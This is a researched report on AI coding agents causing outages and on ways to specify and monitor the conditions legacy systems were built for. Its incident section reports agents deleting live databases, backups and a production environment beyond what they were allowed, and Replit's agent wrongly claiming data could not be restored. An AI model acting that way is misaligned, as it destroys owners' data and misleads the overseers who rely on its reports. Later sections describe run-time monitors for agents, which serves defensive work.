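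The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data because Replit did not separate the development copy from the live database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the agent broke another freeze on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin had complained online that nobody could enforce one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

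The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin had at first believed the agent's claim to the contrary. After an agent makes a mistake, its owner needs a source other than the agent to find out whether the damage is permanent.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in mainland China for about 13 hours. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Cost Explorer shows its customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported the cause two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the service ran in.

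Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The person using Kiro had broader permissions than they should have had. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence".

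The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the broad role explains how it could. The Verge's article, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it takes effect. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. It is therefore fairly well established that the approval safeguard was missing.

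The size of the incident is in dispute. Amazon calls it a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and says no customer inquired about it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that "one region" understates the outage, because AWS runs mainland China as a separate partition and the whole partition lost the service. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving AI tools, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

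Amazon's statement leaves out what the engineers had asked Kiro to change and what Kiro found when it looked, so it's impossible to say which warning signs it missed. Its choice followed a common practice among cloud engineers, who often delete an environment and rebuild it from a script. This does no harm on a test copy, but the environment was live, and Kiro either lacked that information or gave it too little weight. The practice is far more dangerous on legacy systems because they seldom have a script that can rebuild them, so an agent that deleted a 1990s database might have no way to recreate it.

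### PocketOS and an out-of-date wiki

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. PocketOS lost reservations and customer records. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, made the incident public. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

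The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news reports, and its summary doesn't cover the state of the system or any warning signs. However, the result shows that no barrier kept the agent from the backups as well as the database, and a backup offers little protection from an agent that can delete it. Nine seconds is too short for a person watching the screen to understand a command and stop it, so only a barrier already in place could have helped.

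The fourth case involved Amazon's retail website, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. The tool had inferred wrong advice from an out-of-date internal wiki, and an engineer followed the advice. Amazon also says its systems then let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

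The engineer could have noticed the problem by checking the advice against the running system or looking at the wiki page's last edit date. Of the four cases, this one is closest to what a legacy system's owner faces, since the system's manuals may be decades old. A long-serving operator knows which pages colleagues stopped trusting years ago, but an agent can't tell unless someone has marked them.

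### User error and agent error

The Kiro outage required both a misconfigured role, which allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro's choice to delete it. Amazon described the outage as "user error, not AI error", but a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented it even with the misconfigured role.

Amazon has a good practical reason to emphasise the role, because a company can correct a role and verify the correction, but nobody can guarantee what an agent will choose next. Amazon also responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which works against both kinds of error.

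The claim of coincidence is harder to defend, because it depends on how often people and agents make destructive choices when they have the same excessive permissions. Suppose engineers with overly broad roles carry out 100,000 tasks a year and choose a destructive step in one of them, causing about one outage a year. If an agent did the same tasks and made such a choice once in 10,000, there would be about ten outages. An investigator of any one of them would find a misconfigured role and could truthfully report that a person might have done the same, but nine of the ten would not have happened without the agent. Amazon's statement gives no actual rates, so it can't show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence.

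Amazon says the cause of the retail incident was "unrelated to AI", although by its own account an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. Amazon's claim is accurate only if "the cause" means the weakness that let the mistake spread.

In an often sarcastic opinion article, Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, criticises Amazon for blaming its engineers to protect its AI products. The main observation is that, as far as Quinn can recall, AWS has never published a demand for a correction after a routine outage, yet Amazon published two within three weeks when newspapers mentioned AI. Quinn doesn't think that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages are unusually frequent.

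Calling the incident "user error" also doesn't explain why the person acted as they did, which was Allspaw's objection to the SEC's account of Knight Capital. The person using Kiro may not have known how broad the role was, or may have expected Kiro to ask first, as it does by default, and these two problems would need different remedies.

These labels affect what later investigators can find. An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting about the March incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone removed the reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the deletion and Amazon's objections to the coverage. The company may have had a good reason for the change, since it says that the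 incidents were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. But anyone who later searched the final version for incidents involving AI could miss that one.

### Why legacy cases are hard to find

Four cases are far too few to show that agents rarely damage mainframes, ERP systems or plants. These cases come from a part of the industry where people adopted agents early and talk openly about their work. The engineer Vanlightly describes another incident from the same period as Replit's, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Similar incidents on old systems might be less common or less visible for several reasons.

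Agents have probably had fewer chances to do damage on mainframes. According to AI News, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in July 2025 that most customers of its mainframe coding assistant used it to understand their COBOL programs and decide what to modernise. COBOL is a programming language from 1959 that many banks still use. An assistant that only explains programs cannot delete an account, though its bad advice can lead an engineer to delete one. Newer mainframe agents that submit jobs and handle failures have had less time to cause incidents.

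Owners of old systems also have more reason not to disclose incidents. The Replit and PocketOS incidents became public because the founders of two small companies wrote about their losses, and the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. A bank that lost a night's payments would have to explain the disruption to its customers, but it might never mention that an agent had rerun the wrong job. Citigroup's near misses became public only because the Financial Times saw an internal report.

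Some incidents may be recorded as human error, because when an agent works under an employee's login, the system logs every action under the employee's name. Kiro had its operator's permissions, and an investigator with only such a log might not be able to tell which of the two had issued the command. Horizon's duplicate deliveries similarly passed for clerks' mistakes for about five years. Giving each agent a separate account would remove this source of confusion.

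Public incident databases can't fill these gaps because they depend largely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Kiro, *Incident 1442* (2026), dates from 5 April 2026, nearly four months after the outage, and gives only an approximate date for the event. It links to five reports, including Amazon's rebuttal and several articles based on the Financial Times story. The entry would probably not exist without the four sources. Its description records Amazon's denial, but an automatic classifier has labelled AI as the main cause, so a researcher who counted incidents by that label would attribute the outage mainly to AI without examining the dispute.

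Regulators could require better records. But according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, US federal banking agencies spent 2026 excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. Without common guidance, one bank could record a failure as an agent's mistake while another records the same failure as an operator's.

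### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, outages hit several US banks, government agencies and technology companies. AI played a part in at least one of them, but none of the explanations given so far involves an agent operating the system that failed. The causes below come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026).

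| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Communications, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | Work to replace copper wire flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
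| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions, which were delayed | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patching |

The evidence for a link with AI is strongest in the NSA's case. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, including at the NSA.

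The evidence linking the bank outages to patching consists of statements by people who should know but have not published an investigation. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, blamed real-time security patching prompted by AI. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked both the NSA and the banking outages to botched patches. JPMorgan Chase has mentioned only a bug, which may or may not have been in a patch.

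According to three anonymous sources who spoke to The Washington Sun, bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026) repeats the claim in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* but notes that The Next Web had not verified it. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had "fully explained anything".

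The other outages fit this explanation less well. Replacing copper wire has no obvious connection with AI, and Microsoft said that its failure did not stem from "AI / agents", although it did not specify what the faulty fix was for. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, therefore goes further than the evidence. It names AI as the cause when people decided which patches to install and how quickly, which is the opposite of Amazon's mistake. Those people may have had little information to base their decisions on. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

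The pressure behind these decisions comes from the growing number of security flaws to fix. Microsoft's October 2026 monthly update fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. Even if each fix is as safe as before, the chances to break something rise about eightfold. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff working on flaws exposed by an Anthropic model and hired 1,000 contractors to help.

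System owners used to delay installing patches so that other organisations would discover any problems first. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls letting patches "bake in" this way as Chicago's chief information officer. But attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. An outage caused by a hurried patch may still be less damaging than a break-in. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares such an outage to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the bridge collapse.

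In eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), Warner described a strain on old systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change". The article also quotes Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, who warns that companies are cutting the staff who understand how their systems work. The FAA's failure, which happened without an attacker or an AI agent, resembles the one at Browns Ferry, where excess network traffic stopped the pump controllers.

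Hurried patching also makes an agent's job harder. An agent that learned a bank's screens in October might have found in November that a patch had changed how one of them worked. Its notes would then have been misleading, like Amazon's old wiki.

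## Writing down the conditions a system was built for

An agent can recognise that a system has left its normal conditions only if someone, or some program, has specified those conditions. Owners of legacy systems often have no such description to give it. The manual may be lost, or it may be out of date, like the wiki page that misled Amazon's engineer. The owner then has to rebuild the description from what the people who run the system know, records of its past behaviour, its code, and an analysis of how it could cause harm.

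### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars have to write such a description before they can sell a car. They describe the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer has designed its automated driving system to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, traces the definition to SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on levels of automation.

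In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes the manufacturer responsible for setting the conditions that define a car's operating domain, including rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the type of road. The car must check that these conditions hold before the automation starts, detect when one no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary it must stop safely and warn the operator, if it has one. A domain can be very small. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an automated valet parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and normally starts and stops only in parking spaces or designated handover areas.

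According to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023), all software has an operational design domain that follows from its design, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft circulated for comment, applies the idea to AI agents in finance. Its version of the domain covers the task, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. An agent that finds itself outside that domain should halt, refuse or pass the matter to a person.

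The domain can also include what the system is permitted to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at a time when hospital policy forbids it. Such limits are common in office software, which will often accept an entry that the accounts department has forbidden.

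Whoever writes such a list has to decide how to treat conditions it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two options in ASAM OpenODD, a car industry format. A restrictive list excludes any condition it does not mention, while a permissive list includes it. A restrictive list is safer for an agent on a legacy system, since nobody can name every odd state in advance, but the agent will stop more often at first, sometimes unnecessarily.

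Parts of the comparison don't carry over. A carmaker knows its own design and can test it, whereas the people who designed a 1990s ledger may have retired. A car has sensors for rain and light, but an agent may see no sign that a ledger is locked. The car's list covers only the automation's limits, while an agent has to stay within both its own limits and the old system's design envelope. Felske and colleagues met a similar problem with farm machines, which need one set of conditions for driving and another for work such as threshing or sowing.

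### Asking and watching operators

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to take over a screen that clerks use to pay suppliers. The clerks are the obvious people to ask first, because they can explain things that aren't in any log, such as why nobody pays invoices on certain afternoons.

Operators describing their work may leave out what they do without thinking. At Tyler, the Therac-25's operator remembered every step, but the fault also depended on typing speed. A written list of the steps would have omitted the speed, but someone watching the operator type might have noticed it. Watching operators also reveals checks they make outside the system, such as a policy number on a notepad or a phone call to the warehouse.

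Neither observation nor interviews are reliable for rare events. A week of observation would probably have missed the backup screen behind Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, because staff hardly ever used it. The observer should choose days deliberately, including a month end and a day when the usual process is down. Operators can also share a mistaken belief, as the three people who handled the Revlon payment did, and they would then confidently describe a false condition in interviews. Anything an operator reports should be checked against the system, preferably on a test copy.

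### Mining invariants from past runs

A program can look for conditions that held every time the system ran. *Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* describes how Daikon, the most widely used tool for this, works. Daikon adds code that records the values of the program's variables, runs the program on a set of tests, generates possible relationships between the variables from a fixed library of templates, and discards every relationship that a run contradicts. It reports the rest as likely invariants.

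Suppose that the tests contain three payments to one supplier:

| Owed before | Payment | Owed after |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | £120 | £380 |
| £380 | £75 | £305 |
| £305 | £40 | £265 |

The candidate rule "payment is at least £100" fails on the second row. "Owed after equals owed before minus payment" holds for every row and is a real rule of the system. "Payment is at most £120" also holds for every row, but only because nobody tested a larger payment. An agent that mistook this tested range for the system's design limit would refuse an ordinary invoice for more than £120.

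False rules of this kind are common. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026), reviewers judged 50 of Daikon's invariants from six large Java projects without knowing which tool had produced them. They found that 38 (76%) did not hold in general and that Daikon had reported them only because no test contradicted them. Ernst is one of Daikon's creators, so the result is unlikely to reflect bias against it. In *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014), Daikon proposed 62 invariants for a short search routine, and most were invalid for the same reason.

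Arvan and colleagues built an alternative, Oca, in which a language model reads the source code and proposes the candidates. Running the tests then eliminates the false ones, as before. Only 9 of 50 sampled invariants (18%) were wrong. Oca can also express rules that Daikon's templates cannot, such as those that call one of the program's own functions or relate more than three variables.

Invariants learned from ordinary runs can expose a fault that those runs never triggered. The tools Oca and Daikon both learned that one statistical function never returns a negative number. A rounding bug then made the function return about −0.000000000000007 on a later input, which broke that rule. Of 25 real bugs, Oca's invariants exposed nine and Daikon's exposed four, so most of the bugs broke none of the rules that either tool had learned.

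Both tools need a good set of tests and a program the owner can modify, and many legacy systems have neither. An owner can apply the same idea to stored transactions by looking for relationships that hold in every record. That reveals rules about saved data, but not about values that existed only while the program was running.

### Rebuilding the usual order of steps

Process mining recovers the order in which work happens from an event log. Each entry in the log names a case, such as one invoice, and a step, such as "approve", and the entries are in order of time. *Process Mining Manifesto*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues, divides the field into three kinds of work. Discovery builds a model of the process from the log alone, conformance checking compares a log with an existing model, and enhancement adds information to a model, such as how long each step usually takes.

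For the payment screen, discovery might show that clerks match an invoice to a delivery, then get it approved, then pay it. Conformance checking could then identify invoices someone paid before approval. Either finding could surprise an owner whose written procedure describes a different order.

The result depends on the quality of the log. Van der Aalst and colleagues grade logs from one star to five, and give the tables of an ERP system three stars. A payment recorded in those tables can be assumed to exist, but some events may be missing. Steps done on paper or by phone are not recorded at all.

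Even a perfect log covers only a sample of what the system allows. If a process has ten steps that can happen in any order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and a log of 10,000 cases can contain at most 0.3% of them. The manifesto therefore tells analysts to assume that something absent from the log may still be possible. It also describes removing rare activities from a log to get a clearer model. That makes sense for finding bottlenecks, but it could remove the year-end closing from a model meant to keep an agent safe.

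### Why a log cannot show what is forbidden

Suppose the wholesaler's log covers 60,000 payments over five years, none of them made after noon on the last working day of a month. The month-end job may lock the ledger at noon, so that a payment made later would go out twice. Or afternoon payments may be safe, and the clerks simply prefer to finish in the morning. The log would be identical in both cases, even if it covered more years of the same habits. Any method that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer for both, and so be wrong about one of them.

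More data does help to estimate how rare something is. If one payment in 20,000 were of some unusual but permitted kind, the chance of finding none among 60,000 would be (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000, or about 5%. Five years without one is fairly good evidence that such payments are rarer than one in 20,000, but it doesn't show whether the system can handle them. An agent making 5,000 payments a day would meet a one-in-20,000 case every four days on average.

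The opposite error is also possible, because a log can contain forbidden events that nobody caught. Horizon recorded its duplicate cash deliveries as ordinary ones. A model built from that log would include, as normal behaviour, a branch receiving the same cash four times.

Process mining researchers call this the problem of missing negative examples. *Improved Artificial Negative Event Generation* (2012) notes that real logs often contain no record of what must not happen, and tries to generate artificial examples. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) uses a second set of cases that someone has labelled as forbidden, and looks for a model that accepts the normal cases and rejects the labelled ones. A company could collect labelled cases from reversed payments, audit findings and customer complaints. Entries that the system rejected also help, but they reveal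 only the checks its designers built in, not those they left to the operator.

### Working back from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can identify a forbidden action that has never happened, because it starts from possible harms rather than from records of what has happened. It was developed by Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system, the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, programs and AI agents as controllers, and notes that the method also works on systems already in use.

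The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command "release payment":

- The agent does not release a payment that is due, and the supplier stops delivering.
- The agent releases a payment for an invoice that the company has already paid.
- The agent releases a payment at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as before approval.
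- The agent stops too soon or continues too long, for example by leaving a batch half paid.

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two broad kinds of scenario. Either the controller issues an unsafe command, or the system does not properly receive or carry out a safe one.

Suppose the screen shows an invoice as UNPAID until an overnight job has run, even if a payment is already waiting. The agent reads the status correctly, the screen displays the stored value correctly, and the company still pays twice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists as a strength of the method its ability to find losses that occur while every component works properly. The resulting condition is that the agent must search the queue of waiting payments before releasing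 a new one.

STPA depends on the diagram, so if nobody knows that the overnight job exists, the analyst won't draw it and won't find the duplicate. The method also gives no numbers, so it can show that a payment limit is necessary but not what the limit should be. It takes a lot of work, which is why people have begun to use language models for it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one of these language-model tools and finds hazards in it, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

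### What a coding agent missed

An agent that only reads the code would overlook things, even though the code determines what the program does and the agent can read it quickly. A case study from August 2026 gives some idea of how much it would miss. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, move 12 features of an ERP system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The system had been in use for more than two decades.

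Alves, who maintains the old system, began by going through its code by hand and listing 331 instructions that the new version had to reproduce. These included 160 rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 database operations. The agent then migrated each feature in one session without human feedback. The whole job took 59 minutes and cost about $50.

The agent reproduced 231 instructions and failed on 100. Its success rate was 92% on simple features and 47% on the two most complex ones. Of the failures, 42 involved modules next to the feature's main code, such as data imports, reports and email notifications. The agent also left out 22 database operations, 20 rules and 10 connections to other modules. Only six failures were instructions it attempted but got wrong.

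The agent generally found rules written as explicit checks in the main classes. It missed those hidden in a form's events, a query's filter or a setting the program loads at start-up, even though it had access to that code. In the purchasing module, the old program could email senior staff and hold a large request until they approved it. The new version saved the request as open and notified nobody, so the request no longer needed their approval.

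This evidence is indirect because the study tested migrating code rather than listing conditions, and an agent might notice a rule but still fail to rebuild it. The study also covered only one ERP system and one model, in April 2026, and a newer model that could revise its work would probably miss less. But the type of error matters more here than the rate. Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions, so a person who checked an agent's list of conditions line by line might find almost nothing wrong and approve it despite large gaps.

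An owner can reduce the gaps in the agent's list of conditions by asking it to work through each form, scheduled job and start-up setting separately, and by comparing the list with what the operators said. Any condition that appears in only one of the two is worth raising with someone who knows the system.

Some conditions are not in the code, such as the bank's deadline for receiving a payment file. Code also contains its authors' mistakes. An agent that read Horizon's check for duplicate deliveries might have recorded that the system prevents duplicates, although the check never worked.

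### A specification for the payment screen

The wholesaler can now combine its findings. The values below are invented for illustration. The source labels follow Hsu and colleagues, who mark each entry as measured, taken from the system's configuration or a document, stated by a named owner, or absent.

| Kind of condition | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | The amount equals the invoice's unpaid balance and is no more than £50,000 | Document: payment policy |
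| Allowed values | The currency is pounds | Owner: the finance manager, asked after invariant mining found no other currency |
| Required prior state | A manager has approved the invoice | Configuration: approval settings, which match the order found by process mining |
| Required prior state | No payment for the same invoice is waiting in the queue | Measured: a test copy confirmed the duplicate that STPA had predicted |
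| Timing | The agent waits for a reference number before it starts the next payment | Measured: entries on the test copy went missing without the wait |
| Timing | The agent releases the payment before 15:30 on a working day | Document: agreement with the bank |
| Expected changes | The queue gains one payment, the invoice stays UNPAID until the overnight job, and no other record changes | Measured: comparison of the test database before and after |
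| Forbidden periods | Noon on the last working day of the month until the month-end job finishes | Owner: the senior clerk. Configuration: job schedule |
| Forbidden periods | The first working day of the financial year, until someone establishes whether payments are safe | Absent |

The source of a limit matters because the agent can't work out the company's £50,000 limit from the log or the screen. The largest payment in the log might be £48,200, which is only the most the system is known to have handled. The field on the screen might accept anything up to £9,999,999.99, but only because it is wide enough to hold that number. A payment of £49,000 is within policy but larger than any in the log, so a person could watch the first such payment go through.

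The last row is a gap the owner chose to record. Without that row, the agent would have no reason to treat that day differently from any other. Sources can also conflict, for example if the policy sets a limit of £50,000 but the agent's login allows £500,000. Hsu and colleagues want the conflict to stay visible until someone tests which limit applies.

Each condition must also refer to something the agent can read. "The ledger is not busy" is useful only if a screen or query shows whether the month-end job has finished. Checking the conditions during operation is a separate task from writing them down.

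The table will go out of date. Hsu and colleagues give each description an expiry date and a list of changes that invalidate it, such as a new model, a new tool or wider access. The EU's valet parking rules require a process for assessing planned changes to the domain. After a security patch to the payment program, the wholesaler would have to repeat the measurements on the test copy and recheck the configuration, but the policy limit and the agreement with the bank would still stand.

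## Detecting that those conditions no longer hold

The wholesaler's list of conditions protects the payment screen only if something tests those conditions while the agent works. Some tests are simple, such as comparing the clock with the bank's deadline, but others have to detect a state that nobody thought to describe. The four main kinds of run-time check are recognising the screen before the agent acts, testing invariants, comparing the changes an action causes with the expected ones, and scoring how unusual the system's state is. All four can run in an adapter or other conventional software, so they don't depend on the agent to run them.

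### Recognising the screen before acting

Before each action, the program compares what the agent can see with a stored description of the screen where that action belongs. The description might list the screen's title, labels, active buttons and the fields that should be empty. The program then reports either a match or a list of differences. Checking for an empty amount field would have caught the 15 zeros on Citigroup's backup screen.

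The description has to omit details that legitimately vary, such as names and dates, but it can easily omit too much. For example, on the insurer's refund screen, a pattern that allows any number before ITEMS POSTED would accept the zero.

A screen that is still loading also fails to match, so the program should check again a few times before giving up. The software tested in *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reads the state up to five times, half a second apart.

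The main weakness of this check is that the screen can look normal when the system's state is not. At Dalmellington, Horizon showed its usual confirmation screen while recording the same cash again. The state can also change between the check and the action, as Chen and colleagues warn. Running the check after the agent's five seconds of thinking, just before the keystrokes, shortens this gap. Some databases can close it by accepting a change only if the record still has the version number that the agent read.

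The stored description may itself be wrong. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents treat documentation and other prior knowledge as hypotheses, and confirm them with quick exploratory actions before taking consequential ones. This works well in office software, where opening a record rarely changes it. But on a control network even a query can do harm, as Duggan's ping sweeps showed.

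### Testing invariants

An invariant check reads stored values, evaluates a rule and reports any record that breaks it. It is useful because it can reveal a fault whose cause nobody has anticipated. For a cash delivery between two branches, the rule might be that the amount sent equals the amount received. At Dalmellington, this check would have exposed the duplicates even if nobody knew why Horizon made them.

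A transfer may debit one account a moment before it credits the other, and a ledger may not balance until the overnight batch has finished. A program that checks whether debits equal credits before these steps are complete will report an error in a healthy system.

Checking invariants does not catch mistakes that leave the invariants true. If an agent pays the right amount to the wrong supplier, debits still equal credits. Most of the bugs that Arvan and colleagues studied went undetected for this reason.

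An owner can also check the agent against an invariant. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the rule that every figure an agent states must trace back to a result it received from a tool. A similar rule for data entry would catch the phone numbers that UI-CUBE's agents invented for empty fields, because those numbers appeared in no source, but it would miss a real number copied from the wrong customer.

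### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Let P be the set of changes that an action should cause and O the set that it does cause. Each change consists of a record, a field, an old value and a new value. The program receives P before the action and reads O afterwards from the audit log or from two snapshots of the database. It then computes O minus P, which contains the changes that nobody predicted, and P minus O, which contains the predicted changes that didn't happen.

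If the wholesaler's agent releases a payment, P might contain one new entry in the queue. If O contains that entry and a change to the supplier's bank details, then O minus P contains that change, and the program raises an alarm.

The check is only as good as P, the set of predicted changes. If the agent supplies P, its prediction errors will appear as mismatches. In the invoice example from Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, the model correctly predicted only 15 of 44 changes. O minus P would therefore contain the 29 it missed, and P minus O would contain seven that never happened, even though the system had worked as designed. Gupta and colleagues recorded an update with 88 changes; an agent that predicted only the field it had edited would leave the other 87 unexplained.

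An agent like this raises an alarm after almost every action that worked correctly, and people would soon dismiss its alarms, just as Citigroup's traders dismissed their warnings. Ignoring small differences doesn't help, because the change that matters may be a single new payment.

A recorded baseline avoids most of this. The owner performs the action many times under normal conditions, preferably on a test copy, and stores the resulting changes with placeholders for dates and record numbers. The program then raises an alarm if it finds a change that appeared in none of the recorded runs, or if a change that appeared in all of them is missing. This comparison doesn't require knowing the rules that cause the changes, and it can detect missing effects, which the agent tested by Mishra and colleagues never did.

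Baselines have the same gaps as logs. A rare but legitimate variant may be missing from the recorded runs and cause a false alarm when it first appears, and a fault that was already present becomes part of the baseline. O can include changes made by other users, and it misses the effects of an overnight job because they come too late. O may also be difficult to read. Gupta and colleagues point out that audit logs add cost and delay and often require higher permissions.

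A model's prediction may still be the only one available for an action that nobody has recorded. A model can also help explain an alarm, because interpreting one unexpected change is easier than predicting 88.

### Scoring how unusual a state is

The remaining check produces a number instead of a yes or no. It calculates how far a set of measurements, such as response time, queue length and number of warnings, is from its normal values, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, so nobody has to list the possible faults in advance.

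A fault may also develop too slowly for any single measurement to stand out. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses a classical method for this, CUSUM (cumulative sum). After each step, the program adds the latest deviation to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance and never lets the total fall below zero. Suppose responses are taking 0.3 seconds longer than normal and the allowance is 0.1. The total grows by 0.2 per step and reaches a limit of 2 after ten steps. A single slow response would have no lasting effect.

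Scoring a whole screen is harder. A model first converts the screenshot and the instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close to the lists for similar inputs. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested five existing scoring methods on agents for phones, computers and web browsers. With each threshold set so that 95% of familiar cases passed, the best method still let through 49% of the unfamiliar cases on phones, 46% on computers and 32% in browsers.

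GEM, a method for detecting unfamiliar cases, measures how far each case's embedding lies from the centre of the agent's training examples. The training examples' distances form several clusters, and GEM accepts a new case if its distance falls within a set range around any of them. It classified every case correctly on five of eight datasets. However, the unfamiliar cases seem to have come from separate collections of screenshots and instructions, which may differ in style as well as content, whereas a legacy program in an abnormal state may look almost the same as usual. Accuracy also depended on which model produced the embeddings, and on phones it ranged from 99.8% with one model to 33% with another. Makers of commercial models often don't give customers access to internal embeddings, so the owner may need a separate model to score cases.

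Speed affects where an owner can use such a score. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that a small specialised detector took 32 milliseconds and scored 0.88 to 0.94 on artificial tests, where 1 means no missed problems and no false alarms. Language models acting as judges reached 0.95 but took more than half a second. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, so their accuracy evidently varies a lot between tests.

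An unusual state, such as the first payment to a new supplier, may be harmless, and a dangerous state may look ordinary. An anomaly score therefore works best for choosing which states to check more closely.

### Conformal prediction

Every score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing one so that the owner knows the rate of false alarms in advance. The owner first collects scores from n normal runs, known as the calibration set. For each new run, the program calculates:

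p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few normal runs looked this unusual. If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 4%. If the owner has set the program to raise an alarm when p is 5% or lower, it raises one here. If 12 scores were at least as high, p would be 13% and the program would not raise an alarm.

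A normal run is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. When its score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it lands in the top five 5% of the time. Ties can only make alarms rarer. The guarantee holds for any scoring method. As *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) explains, the program can calculate the calibration scores beforehand, so little computation is left for run time.

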